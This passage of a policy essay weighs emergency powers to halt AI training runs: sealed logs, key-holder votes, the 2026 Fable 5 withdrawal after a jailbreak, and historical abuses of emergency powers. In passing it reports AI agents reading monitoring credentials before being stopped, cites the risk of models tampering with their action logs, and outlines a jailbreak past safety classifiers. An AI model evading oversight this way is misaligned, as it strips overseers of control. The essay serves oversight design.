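Anthropic redacted the next assessment more heavily. METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October to estimate how much AI was accelerating the company's research. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the speed-up estimates in the public and private versions of the August risk report. The public version put the speed-up at "not yet by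 a factor of 2", while the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

The trivial difference in measurement between "not yet two" and "about two" would decide whether key-holders could use powers that begin at two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

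Anthropic's reason for the redactions is respectable, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could make the race more dangerous. But a company that wanted to hide something embarrassing would give the same reason. METR's terms partly address this problem by allowing it to disclose that Anthropic redacted something and whether any finding depended heavily on it. Key-holders could insist on the same statement with every briefing, so they would at least know when to distrust a summary.

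More evidence can also reassure reviewers. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report in May, it wrote that on the report's evidence alone it would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Other evidence, including METR's own tests, persuaded it to accept that conclusion. Key-holders who see too little evidence may stop a harmless run or miss a dangerous one.

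### Remedies that can themselves be abused

A key-holder who may not see the evidence can send a cleared representative, someone who has passed security checks, to read the secret material and advise the key-holder how to vote. Anthropic has tried something close to this since October 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a METR team with access much like an employee's, and says evaluators should hold no equity in the company. METR (2026) sorts what it knows into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

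Governments' representatives would be harder to trust than METR's, because some would be tempted to spy. If each of nine representatives independently has a 5% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one leaks is 37%. With three representatives, each serving three key-holders, the chance falls to 14%, but one mistaken or captured representative can sway three votes.

Whoever grants clearances can use that power to keep out awkward people, so a regime should clear the representatives and their deputies long before they are needed. It must also settle what they may say after seeing secret material. In British national-security cases, a cleared lawyer called a special advocate reads the secret evidence on behalf of someone who can't, and then generally needs permission to discuss the case with that person. Under such a rule, a representative could tell a key-holder to vote yes but couldn't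 explain why, so the representative would in effect control the vote.

An evidence package is a list, agreed in advance, of what key-holders receive with any request to stop a run. A sensible package would include the original reading, the innocent explanations engineers have considered, any disagreement among the engineers, and a statement of what is missing and whether it matters. Because the list is already settled, nobody has to negotiate each item during an emergency.

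The people who fill in the package can still slant it. In October 2002 the US government produced a secret intelligence estimate of Iraq's weapons and a shorter version for the public. The Senate's intelligence committee later criticised the public version for dropping caveats in the secret one. All senators could read the secret version, but by most accounts only a handful read it in full before they voted to authorise war. A package should therefore be short enough to read, and the cleared representatives should check it against the original evidence before it goes out.

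Sealed logs deal with the limit on learning. The site records what its chips are doing all the time, but encrypts the records so that nobody can read them until several parties consent. The usual method is secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. To require any three of five parties, the designer hides the key s in a curve:

f(x) = s + ax + bx²

The numbers a and b are random, and each party receives one point on the curve. Three points determine the curve and therefore s. With only two points, every value of s remains equally possible, so two parties who collude learn nothing about s. Shamir did the arithmetic in a finite number system to make this exact.

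The obvious abuse is for an overseer to invent a suspicion in order to read a company's methods. Using separate keys for each job and for every few hours of records would limit how much can be read with a single consent. The parties must also be independent of each other. The designers of the Clipper chip split its keys between two agencies, but both belonged to the US executive branch, so few critics were reassured. Any three of the five parties can also protect a favoured company by refusing to open a log.

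A log is also only as reliable as the system that writes it. Rein (2026) argues in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that developers should treat the tools that record an AI's actions as security-critical, because a capable model might tamper with them. OpenAI's agents read the credentials for the company's sensors before anyone stopped them.

### From a suspicious reading to a vote

Suppose the million-chip run has 35 hours left when a network monitor records outgoing traffic that the declared job shouldn't need. The compliance check shows no breach. Stopping the run requires five of nine key-holders to agree. The durations below are invented but plausible.

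| Step | Without the remedies | With the remedies |
|---|---|---|
| An analyst rules out a faulty monitor | Hours 0–2 | Hours 0–2 |
| Overseers get access to the logs | Hours 2–14, after talks with the developer's lawyers | Hours 2–3, after three of five parties consent |
| Engineers work out what the run is doing | Hours 14–20 | Hours 3–9, with the representatives reading alongside |
| Staff prepare the evidence for key-holders | Hours 20–24, while the developer contests each line | Hours 9–10, using the agreed package |
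| Key-holders ask to see what is missing | Hours 24–36 | No wait, because their representatives have seen it |
| Key-holders vote | Hours 36–40 | Hours 10–14 |

Together, the three remedies move the end of the vote from five hours after the run ends to 21 hours before, which leaves time to carry out the stop and confirm it. The sealed log saves 11 hours, the representatives 12 and the package three. With the log alone, the vote would end at hour 29, and with the representatives alone at hour 28, both before the run ends. With the package alone, it would end at hour 37, which is too late. A regime that can afford only one remedy should therefore not choose the package, although it is the cheapest and the least open to spying.

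The slower run, with 100,000 chips, would have about 348 hours left at the same point. Even the 40-hour procedure would finish with nearly 13 days to spare, so the case for opening secret logs in an hour would be much weaker.

The six hours allowed for the engineers are the least certain figure. In one case that Rein links to, OpenAI's monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began to review it three minutes later, and the company killed the run 2.5 hours after that. But those were insiders examining their own system, and the same company took 22 days to get from its June alert to its first stops. With all the remedies in place, the engineers could take up to 27 hours and the vote would still end before the run did. If they needed longer, the key-holders would have to decide whether to stop a run that nobody could yet explain to them.

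## How emergency powers have been used and abused

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw two AI models within hours, on evidence that the company disputed. No other case comes as close to an emergency stop imposed on a developer from outside. Customers were already using the models, so the case did not test halting a training run, but officials faced the same choice between acting on thin evidence and waiting for more.

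### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organisations that use it to defend their systems. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests resembling hacking. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get past such safeguards.

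On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about another matter, and they urged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). At least five other companies rang officials that evening or the next morning, according to *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026).

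| Date (Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | A letter arrives from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Anthropic has taken both models offline for everyone |
| 26 June | Commerce lets more than 100 US institutions use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
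| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Lutnick's letter required a licence "until further notice" for Anthropic to give any foreign national access to either model, as News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and some of its staff are foreign, so it shut the models down for everyone. The government went from Jassy's tip to a confirmed stop in little more than a day, while OpenAI took far longer to stop its own agents that summer.

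### What the two sides say happened

According to Anthropic, the jailbreak was a request to Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. The model identified several vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could reproduce the exploit, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic showed Amazon's findings to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with those findings.

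David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the administration's account on X. He said a trusted partner had shown a way past the barrier between the consumer model and Mythos's hacking abilities. Officials then asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and he refused, according to Sacks. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) quotes Sacks as saying the government then acted "reluctantly". Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports that a senior official attributed the order to the company's "recklessness".

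Anthropic's test results make it likely that the jailbreak was minor. Anthropic has an interest in that finding, but the results are specific enough for outsiders to replicate, and the government has published nothing comparable. But officials didn't have those results on 12 June. They had a warning from a company with billions invested in Anthropic, about a model whose abilities Anthropic itself had called too dangerous for general release. So they may have acted in good faith even if they were wrong about the jailbreak.

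The two sides also disagree about warnings. Axios' source says Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned launch and heard no objection, and a person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved it (carried in the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). An official says the administration spent hours on the day itself trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. Anthropic's side says the 1 p.m. call came with no details of the threat. These accounts could both be true if officials spent hours pressing Anthropic without describing the threat.

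Semafor, citing a single source, reported that another possible motive was a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this in the talks about the jailbreak. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* points out that when officials decide in private on contested facts, outsiders can't tell which theory of control the government is applying.

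### Using export law as an off-switch

Lutnick sent an "is informed" letter, export lawyers' term for a private notice that a company now needs a licence for something. The Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chip technology to China, but never one this broad, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Lutnick cited a regulation about military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but his order covered foreigners of every nationality. He also relied on a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technology. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power before.

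It is doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything. US law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. But a Fable 5 user never sees the model's weights or source code, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat the model's answers as a release of the technology. The government could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on enough of its answers.

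Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. His main complaint is that the order did not specify what level of danger justified it, or what another company would have to do to receive one. He argues that if the government is going to switch frontier models on and off, Congress must write a framework with real standards and a defined process. Amodei had asked for a blocking power with safeguards against favouritism only days before the letter arrived.

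No court ruled on any of this. A legal software company, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June but dropped its case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. A short emergency order does less harm than a long one, but it is also likely to end before a judge can decide whether it was lawful.

### Was it an abuse?

Some evidence supports the suspicion that a grudge motivated the June order. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic after a quarrel over military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Officials put no similar controls on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which according to Anthropic could find the same flaws. The R Street Institute adds that an executive order earlier that month had explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing of frontier models.

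There is also evidence on the other side. Anthropic was not the only target for long, since an official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level would have to go through the administration, and OpenAI soon limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Officials met Anthropic's engineers within days and restored access to the models in under three weeks. Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out the case for acting first, which is that if a jailbreak might be giving foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course is to stop access and argue about the technical merits afterwards. Even fierce critics accept that somebody needs this power. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the order "entirely arbitrary" but thinks a licensing regime may be necessary. The blog post *The Once and Future Fable 3* denies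 that there was any jailbreak, but says the White House must be able to demand that such a model go offline.

Without published reasons, outsiders can't settle the question.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick lifted the order after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. These terms are reasonable, but Anthropic agreed to them while its best product was off the market and it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. The order applied "until further notice", which gave him leverage that an official with bad motives could have used to extract much worse terms.

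### How the three limits would have changed the order

A k-of-n rule would have delayed the shutdown by a few hours at most. If key-holders had needed four hours to vote after Lutnick's letter was ready, the models would have gone offline at about two in the morning instead of ten at night. If they had started during the afternoon's arguments, there might have been no delay. Whether the vote would have improved the decision depends on who held the keys. Bessent and Lutnick both serve at the president's pleasure, so requiring both signatures would have added little independent judgement. An outsider might have asked whether other models could do the same thing, which Anthropic's engineers could have tested.

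A narrower power would have improved the order most. Officials were worried about help with hacking, but export law let them sort users only by nationality, so the order cut off American programmers and the defenders who were using Mythos 5 to find flaws before attackers did. Rozenshtein warns that controls on foreign staff could also lock out some of the researchers needed for a repair. Anthropic's eventual repair was a narrow one, a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time and passes the blocked requests to an older model, though it also refuses more harmless requests. If officials could have required all hacking requests to go to the older model for a few days, that would have dealt with the danger they described and left everything else running.

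But narrowness also helps to explain what went wrong. Commerce had no power to suspend a dangerous model, so it stretched its power over exports. Designers who give overseers only a few permitted actions should expect them to stretch one if none fits the emergency.

Secrecy made the order worse without making it faster. Anthropic complains in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government offered only verbal evidence, and the company had to work out for itself which report had prompted the directive. If officials had handed over Amazon's report when they first called, the engineers could have started checking it immediately. But a strict limit on what Amazon could tell the government might have kept officials from ever learning of the jailbreak.

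A precautionary pause in a training run would be less disruptive than this stop was, because it would take nothing away from customers. But officials would probably have even less evidence to go on. Fable 5 was on sale, so Amazon could probe it and Anthropic could compare it with rival models. Hardly anybody outside the developer can do either with a half-trained model.

### Letters that claimed an emergency

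The FBI's "exigent letters" stayed secret for years, whereas Anthropic announced the June order the same evening. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, a telephone company analyst moved into the FBI's New York office to help agents trace the hijackers' calls. Agents at first brought him grand jury subpoenas, but later brought letters that cited "exigent circumstances" and promised that a subpoena would follow.

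Agents who had learned the practice in New York took it to a new unit at headquarters. The unit issued at least 722 letters between March 2003 and November 2006, covering more than 2,000 phone numbers, according to Fine (2010), in *Statement of Glenn A. Fine, Inspector General, U.S. Department of Justice*. In 2007, the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, which Fine led, had counted 739 letters and about 3,000 numbers for a slightly shorter period. The unit sent many of the letters when there was no emergency, and in most cases nobody had asked for the promised subpoena.

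To use the proper route, a national security letter, a case agent needed approval from four people, including a lawyer, whereas an exigent letter needed no approval. Staff told investigators that they had assumed someone else had approved the letters, had inherited the practice, or had noticed that the phone companies accepted them. Eventually phone company employees wrote some of the letters for agents to sign. Agents also asked for records on at least 3,500 phone numbers by e-mail, in person or on post-it notes.

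The law already had an emergency exception that let a phone company volunteer records if it reasonably believed that somebody was in immediate danger of death or serious injury. FBI officials admitted that they had not relied on this exception at the time, although the bureau later tried to invoke it. Relying on it would have required someone to state a danger that others could check, which citing "exigent circumstances" did not.

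FBI lawyers learned of the letters in late 2004 and tried to limit them, but the FBI kept using them for more than two years. The practice came to light because Congress had ordered the inspector general to audit the FBI's national security letters. Once his staff started asking questions, officials issued 11 "blanket" letters to cover past requests, which the law did not allow. The FBI stopped the practice after his 2007 report and later purged the records for nearly a fifth of the numbers involved. Prosecutors declined to charge anyone.

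An overseer of compute could fall into the same habit with the sealed logs described earlier, by asking a cooperative data centre to open its records on the promise that the key-holders' consent would follow.

### Hospital records behind the glass

Some emergency exceptions become routine even when nobody lies about the need for them. Many hospitals have a break-glass provision, which lets someone bypass normal limits in an emergency, usually subject to logging and later review. A doctor with an unconscious patient can't wait for an administrator to grant access to the patient's file, so the doctor enters a reason and the system opens the file.

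*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a hospital that relied heavily on such exceptions. Staff used them so often and so widely that they could not sensibly be called exceptions. Auditing the log for misuse was infeasible because it was huge and staff gave uninformative reasons or picked one from a ready-made list. A later review, *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, cites Norwegian figures showing that 12,298 staff, about 45% of users, had used self-authorisation to open roughly half of 100,000 patient records.

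An auditor who spent ten minutes on each of those 50,000 records would need more than 8,000 hours, or over four years of full-time work. The next batch would arrive with nearly all of them still unchecked.

Most of these people were presumably looking after patients. The ordinary access rules did not fit the way a hospital works, so staff had to use the exception. But a nurse who opened a celebrity's file out of curiosity would have left the same kind of log entry as a nurse who was treating the celebrity. Logging protects against abuse only if the exception is used rarely enough for someone to read the entries. Emergency use should be easier to keep rare for stopping training runs than for opening patients' files, unless overseers start using it for ordinary disputes because the ordinary procedure is too slow.

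### Emergencies that outlived their cause

In the 1970s a US Senate committee found that four national emergencies were still legally in force, the oldest from 1933. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, under which an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. President Carter declared a national emergency in November 1979, when Iran was holding American diplomats hostage. The hostages came home in January 1981, and every president since has renewed the emergency. More than 40 national emergencies are now in force.

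Most of the long-running national emergencies in the United States support sanctions on foreign governments and individuals. Many of those sanctions are popular in Congress, so an emergency can last for years without being abused. But the expiry date does very little to limit the president's power, because the president can extend an emergency with a signature, although the renewals are public. The National Emergencies Act also told Congress to consider ending each emergency every six months, which it almost never did in the first four decades. Congress could originally end an emergency by its own vote, but it lost that power after a Supreme Court ruling in 1983 and now needs the president's agreement or enough votes to override a veto. In 2019 it voted twice to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall, and he vetoed both resolutions.

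Temporary permissions can do harm when they are forgotten, as well as when they are renewed. In November 2021 Ronin, the cryptocurrency network with the 5-of-9 rule, had so many users that Sky Mavis, the company that held four of the keys, obtained temporary permission to sign for another key-holder. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission. In March 2022 thieves broke into Sky Mavis's systems, took its four keys and used the old permission to get the fifth signature they needed to steal about $620 million. The company found out six days later, when a customer could not withdraw money.

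Sky Mavis had a good reason for the exception and did not misuse it. If somebody had deleted it in December, the thieves would have had to break into a second organisation.

### Powers put to other uses

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who declares an emergency over an unusual foreign threat "regulate" imports, among other things. For nearly fifty years presidents used the Act mainly to impose sanctions. In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over fentanyl and over the trade deficit, and used them to put tariffs on goods from most of the world. It is hard to call the trade deficit unusual, since the United States had run one every year since 1976.

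The specialist trade court ruled against the tariffs in May 2025, but the government kept collecting them while it appealed. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, that the Act does not authorise tariffs. By then importers had paid well over $100 billion. Three justices thought that the word "regulate" did cover tariffs, so the government's reading was not absurd. Courts can correct a government that uses a power beyond what the law allows, but here they took about a year, which would be too slow to help a developer whose training run lasts 14.5 days.

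Internet shutdowns are the closest precedent for what decentralists fear from an off switch for compute. The campaign group Access Now counted 296 shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024. Governments usually cite public safety during conflicts or protests, but some have also shut down the internet to stop cheating in exams. The Indian state of Rajasthan suspended mobile internet during an exam for teachers in September 2021, although national rules reserve shutdowns for public emergencies and public safety. In Kashmir, the Indian government cut phone and internet connections in August 2019 and did not restore fast mobile internet until February 2021.

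India's Supreme Court ruled in January 2020 that governments must publish internet shutdown orders so that people can challenge them. Nearly two years later, a parliamentary committee found that the national government kept no records of shutdowns. The public therefore still depends on counts by campaigners and on engineers who monitor losses of internet traffic.

These shutdowns also suggest how region locks could be abused. A regional shutdown can't single out one critic, but critics often live near each other, and a government that wants to silence a protest is willing to inconvenience everyone else in the area.

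### Strangers with the emergency key

Technology companies will hand over some customer data without a court order if police tell them that a life is at risk. In the United States they rely on the emergency exception that the FBI neglected. In 2021 hackers exploited it by sending forged requests, some from police e-mail accounts they had broken into. Apple and Meta were among the companies that supplied customers' addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, as Bloomberg revealed in March 2022. Meta received about 21,700 emergency requests worldwide in the first half of 2021 and provided data for 77% of them, but it is not publicly known how many were forged.

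Someone may die if a company delays a genuine request, and the forgers relied on this. Staff check less carefully under an emergency procedure, so it attracts people who would fail a careful check. The FBI was still warning companies about forged requests in November 2024.

Beanstalk, the cryptocurrency project that a thief emptied in 2022, had a stricter rule on paper. A proposal could take effect after one day instead of about a week if two-thirds of the voting power supported it. The thief used the rule in three steps:

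1. They posted a proposal to transfer the project's assets to themselves, and waited a day.
2. They took out a "flash loan" of about $1 billion, a loan that the borrower takes out and repays within a single transaction, and used it to buy more than two-thirds of the votes.
3. They passed the proposal, collected the assets and repaid the loan, all within seconds.

The project lost about $182 million, of which the thief kept around $76 million. The theft was public immediately. The proposal had also been public for a day, but nobody was responsible for reading it. The two-thirds threshold didn't stop the theft because it counted tokens rather than people, and a single borrower could meet it by owning enough tokens for a few seconds.

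Beanstalk's emergency vote could move money, unlike the power to pause payments that Compound lacked.

### How long outsiders took to notice

The table compares how long it took before outsiders knew about some of these uses of power, and how long before each one ended.

| Case | Until outsiders knew | Until it ended |
|---|---|---|
| FBI exigent letters at headquarters | 4 years | 4 years |
| Forged emergency data requests | Most of a year | Continuing in 2024 |
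| Kashmir internet restrictions | At once | 18 months |
| US emergency tariffs | At once | About a year |
| Order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Same evening | 18 days |

The FBI stopped sending its letters almost immediately after they were exposed, because it had no defence for them. Exposure had much less effect on tariffs or in Kashmir, where governments were willing to defend their actions publicly. Publicity therefore works best against an overseer who would be embarrassed by it. If the overseer would not be, someone else must have the power to end the measure, or the measure must expire automatically.

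### Emergency constitutions compared

The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt have compared countries to try to find out whether stronger emergency powers are worth having on balance, which individual scandals can't show. About nine in ten constitutions contain emergency provisions, which differ in who may declare an emergency, who must approve it and what extra powers the government gains.

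In *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022), Bjørnskov and Voigt found that the more advantages a constitution gave the executive in an emergency, the more people died in natural disasters of similar severity. Basic human rights also suffered more after disasters where governments could declare an emergency more easily. Bjørnskov and Voigt had not expected the higher death tolls, and they think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their power.

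This is a correlation, and it may have other explanations. For example, countries with weak institutions may both write strong emergency powers into their constitutions and run poor rescue services. The comparison with AI is also loose. After an earthquake, a government needs the cooperation of thousands of local officials and volunteers, and it may lose some of that by taking control. To stop a training run, it needs only one data centre to comply. The finding about easy declarations probably transfers better, because it concerns how those in power act when an emergency is easy to declare, whatever the emergency. It supports making emergency powers hard to invoke, but doing so slows the response when the danger is real.

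### Powers that came back

The attacks that led to the exigent letters also produced one of the best examples of restraint. At about 9:45 on the morning of 11 September 2001, Ben Sliney, the national operations manager at the US air traffic command centre, ordered every civilian aircraft over the country to land at the nearest airport. It was his first day in the job, and by most accounts he did not ask his superiors first. The order covered every aircraft because no rule existed for hijackers who used airliners as missiles, and nobody knew how many more there were. Controllers guided about 4,500 aircraft to the ground without an accident, and commercial flights resumed on 13 September.

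The grounding was a blanket pause against a novel danger, ordered on weak evidence by a fairly junior official, and the authorities ended it in two days. A quick end was likely because everybody could see the pause, airlines were losing money by the hour, and hundreds of thousands of stranded passengers wanted to go home. The FBI's letters were secret and made agents' work easier, so hardly anyone had a reason to end them. A pause on AI training would be more like the grounding, because the developers would know about it and complain loudly. But the authorities did not give up all the powers of that period. In 2003 the aviation authorities introduced special flight restrictions around Washington as a temporary measure, and in 2009 the restrictions became permanent.

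On 14 February 2022 the Canadian government invoked the Emergencies Act against lorry drivers and other protesters who had blocked central Ottawa and several border crossings, and banks froze about 280 accounts. The government gave up its emergency powers nine days later. The Act required an inquiry, whose commissioner concluded in 2023, with some reluctance, that the government had met the legal threshold. A federal judge decided in 2024 that it had not, and an appeal court agreed in January 2026.

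A government may give up a power promptly and still have used it unlawfully. Canadians can argue about whether theirs did because the law forced the government to explain itself and open its records, even after the emergency was over. Nobody has had to explain the order against Fable 5 or open the records on it.

The abuses far outnumber these two cases and the rescue of Silicon Valley Bank's depositors, but that is poor evidence of how common restraint is, because inspectors general, journalists and courts look for abuse. Nobody investigates an official who considered using an emergency power and decided against it, and a genuine request that a company answers in ten minutes doesn't make the news. Most of the 21,700 emergency requests to Meta may well have been honest. Some abuses must also have gone undiscovered, particularly where the records are secret, so abuse could be either more or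 less common than the known cases suggest. The cases are much better evidence of how people misuse emergency powers than of how often they do, and they can't provide a realistic figure to replace the 10% chance of capture in the nine-key-holder model.

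## Writing the emergency exception

Officials who abused emergency powers often relied on wording that let them act without stating a danger, or on permissions with no effective end. Careful drafting could close some of those gaps. The exception would also have to let an honest overseer stop a training run that no rule anticipated, perhaps within hours. Legal scholars disagree about how to write such powers, and even whether to write them down.

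### Three theories of emergency power

In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the constitutional lawyer Bruce Ackerman argues that states of emergency should be easy to declare but hard to prolong. The executive could act alone for about a week, until the legislature met. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for two or three months. After that, the government would need 60% of the votes for the next two months, 70% for the two after that, and 80% from then on.

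Ackerman would reverse the default in the US National Emergencies Act, so that an emergency ends unless legislators vote to continue it. A little over a fifth of legislators could eventually end a measure that the country still needs, but a danger that lasts many months leaves time to pass an ordinary law about it.

South Africa's constitution has a milder version. A state of emergency lasts 21 days, parliament can extend it once by a simple majority, and later extensions need 60%. During Covid-19, the government instead declared a "state of disaster" under a different law, which let a minister extend it a month at a time without a vote. The government kept it in place for two years. Strict limits on one emergency power therefore do little to restrain officials who can use another with looser limits.

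Oren Gross worries that emergency powers written into law spread into normal times. In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), he argues that the law should keep its ordinary limits, and that an official who believes that only breaking them can prevent a disaster should break them, say so publicly, and ask for ratification afterwards. Ratification could take the form of an indemnity from the legislature or a jury's refusal to convict. If the public disapproves, the official faces the usual penalties. Abraham Lincoln did something similar in 1861, when he suspended detainees' right to challenge their imprisonment in court and then defended the decision before Congress. In 1863, Congress passed a law authorising suspension.

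A frightened public may ratify almost anything, especially if the harm fell on unpopular people. Gross replies that officials can't be sure of approval, so only those convinced of the need will take the risk. His idea is also hard to apply to compute in practice, because an official can't break a rule that a chip enforces, and a data-centre operator may refuse an order it knows is illegal. It works better for an engineer who can stop the job. The law could protect staff who do so in good faith and report it at once.

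Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue in *Terror in the Balance* (2007) that courts and legislators should mostly defer to the executive in an emergency, as they usually have. They say the executive moves faster, knows more and can keep secrets, and that judges who second-guess it also make mistakes. Critics answer that the harm from emergency measures often falls on outsiders with few votes, so the executive has little reason to weigh it properly.

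The claim about knowledge is weak for compute, because the developer knows most about a training run. The officials who ordered Fable 5 offline in June 2026 had not tested whether other models could do the same things. The argument from speed is much stronger, since no court or parliament can judge a novel danger in an hour. It justifies letting the executive act first, but not leaving it in sole charge afterwards.

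### Acting first and going to court within days

American surveillance law already combines a fast start with outside approval. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) normally requires the government to get an order from a special court before it wiretaps a suspected spy or terrorist in the United States. In an emergency, the Attorney General can start first:

1. The Attorney General determines that there is no time to get an order and that the facts would justify one.
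2. The Attorney General tells a judge when authorising the surveillance.
3. The government applies for an order as soon as it can, and within seven days at most.
4. Without an order, the surveillance must stop once the government has the information it wanted, when the judge refuses, or after seven days, whichever comes first.
5. If no order follows, the government generally can't use what it collected as evidence.

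If the court does nothing, the power lapses. Officials also have less motive for an unjustified wiretap, because they lose most of its benefit. But Congress has extended the deadline from 24 hours in 1978 to 72 hours in 2001 and seven days in 2008.

The emergency procedure lets the government act before the court decides, but the Attorney General must already have the facts needed for a full order. After September 2001, President Bush let the National Security Agency bypass the court for some calls. When the press revealed this in December 2005, officials defended it partly by saying that the emergency procedure was still too slow, because lawyers had to assemble a complete case before surveillance could start. Their defence was self-serving, but the delay they described is a real problem. When a run is dangerous in a new way, nobody will have a complete case in the first hours, so the first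 pause needs a lower standard of evidence than any extension.

The FISA court also usually hears only the government's side. By a widely reported count, it refused 11 of about 33,900 applications between 1979 and 2012. The court's defenders say the government amends or withdraws weak applications before a formal refusal. Even so, in 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. A compute court could do better, because a developer notices when its training run stops and can argue against the order.

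### The parts of a break-glass provision

The trigger is the condition that must hold before anyone can act. The strictest kind requires harm to have already happened, which makes a pretext hard to invent but prevents anyone from stopping a dangerous run before it hurts people. A looser kind requires "imminent danger", which an official with a grudge can easily claim. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticizes recent American proposals for relying on such subjective standards without saying what evidence would meet them. It calls for triggers based on observable events, such as a model acting outside its test environment.

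An exception limited to a list of events would miss novel dangers, but a drafter can specify the evidence required without specifying the danger. The official would have to name a specific observation that others can check and explain why innocent explanations don't account for it, but would not have to predict what the model will do. The FBI agents who cited "exigent circumstances" could not have met this test for most of their letters.

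Whoever may act in an emergency could abuse the power or fail to use it in time, and reducing one risk can increase the other. A single minister can act quickly and answer to parliament, but may use the power against the president's enemies. A committee is harder to misuse but slower. An official may also be too sympathetic to the company to stop it. Letting any of several officers act alone guards against that, but raises the chance that one of them will act in bad faith, so the rules must limit the action itself enough to keep that officer from doing much damage.

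An emergency exception can give officials a closed list of permitted actions or allow "whatever is proportionate". Open wording lets an official demand things unrelated to the danger, while a closed list may lack the action that a new danger requires. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) advises officials to look for the least disruptive action that would end the incident, and to find out who controls it and how to reach them. For a training run, a short list is enough because pausing works whatever the model is learning. The list should forbid officials from deleting the model's weights, because nobody could undo that, and from copying them, because a copy would tempt spies.

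A time limit guards against emergency pauses that continue after their cause is gone, and against officials who demand concessions in return for ending a pause. A fixed number of hours is better than "until the danger has passed", which lets the official decide when the pause ends. The exception should also limit how many times an official can repeat a pause.

Requiring notice whenever the emergency exception is used helps expose secret use. The developer needs the evidence immediately so that it can check it, which Anthropic could not do in June. Key-holders and a judge need it almost as soon. The public can be told a few days later if publicity would help an attacker. Notice should also be sent through a channel outside the affected network, because in July OpenAI's agents were reading stored credentials while staff decided how to respond.

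A court, an inspector or a technical panel can review emergency orders. Review protects the developer best if an order lapses when the reviewers fail to respond. Reviewers should also examine expired orders, because otherwise officials will never have to explain orders that end before review.

A penalty for misuse has to deter dishonest officials without making honest ones afraid to act. An officer who risks prison for a false alarm will wait for certainty, so the offence should be lying about the evidence or hiding a personal interest, not being wrong. Automatic suspension after an adverse review would apply even if prosecutors declined to bring a case, as they did over the FBI's letters.

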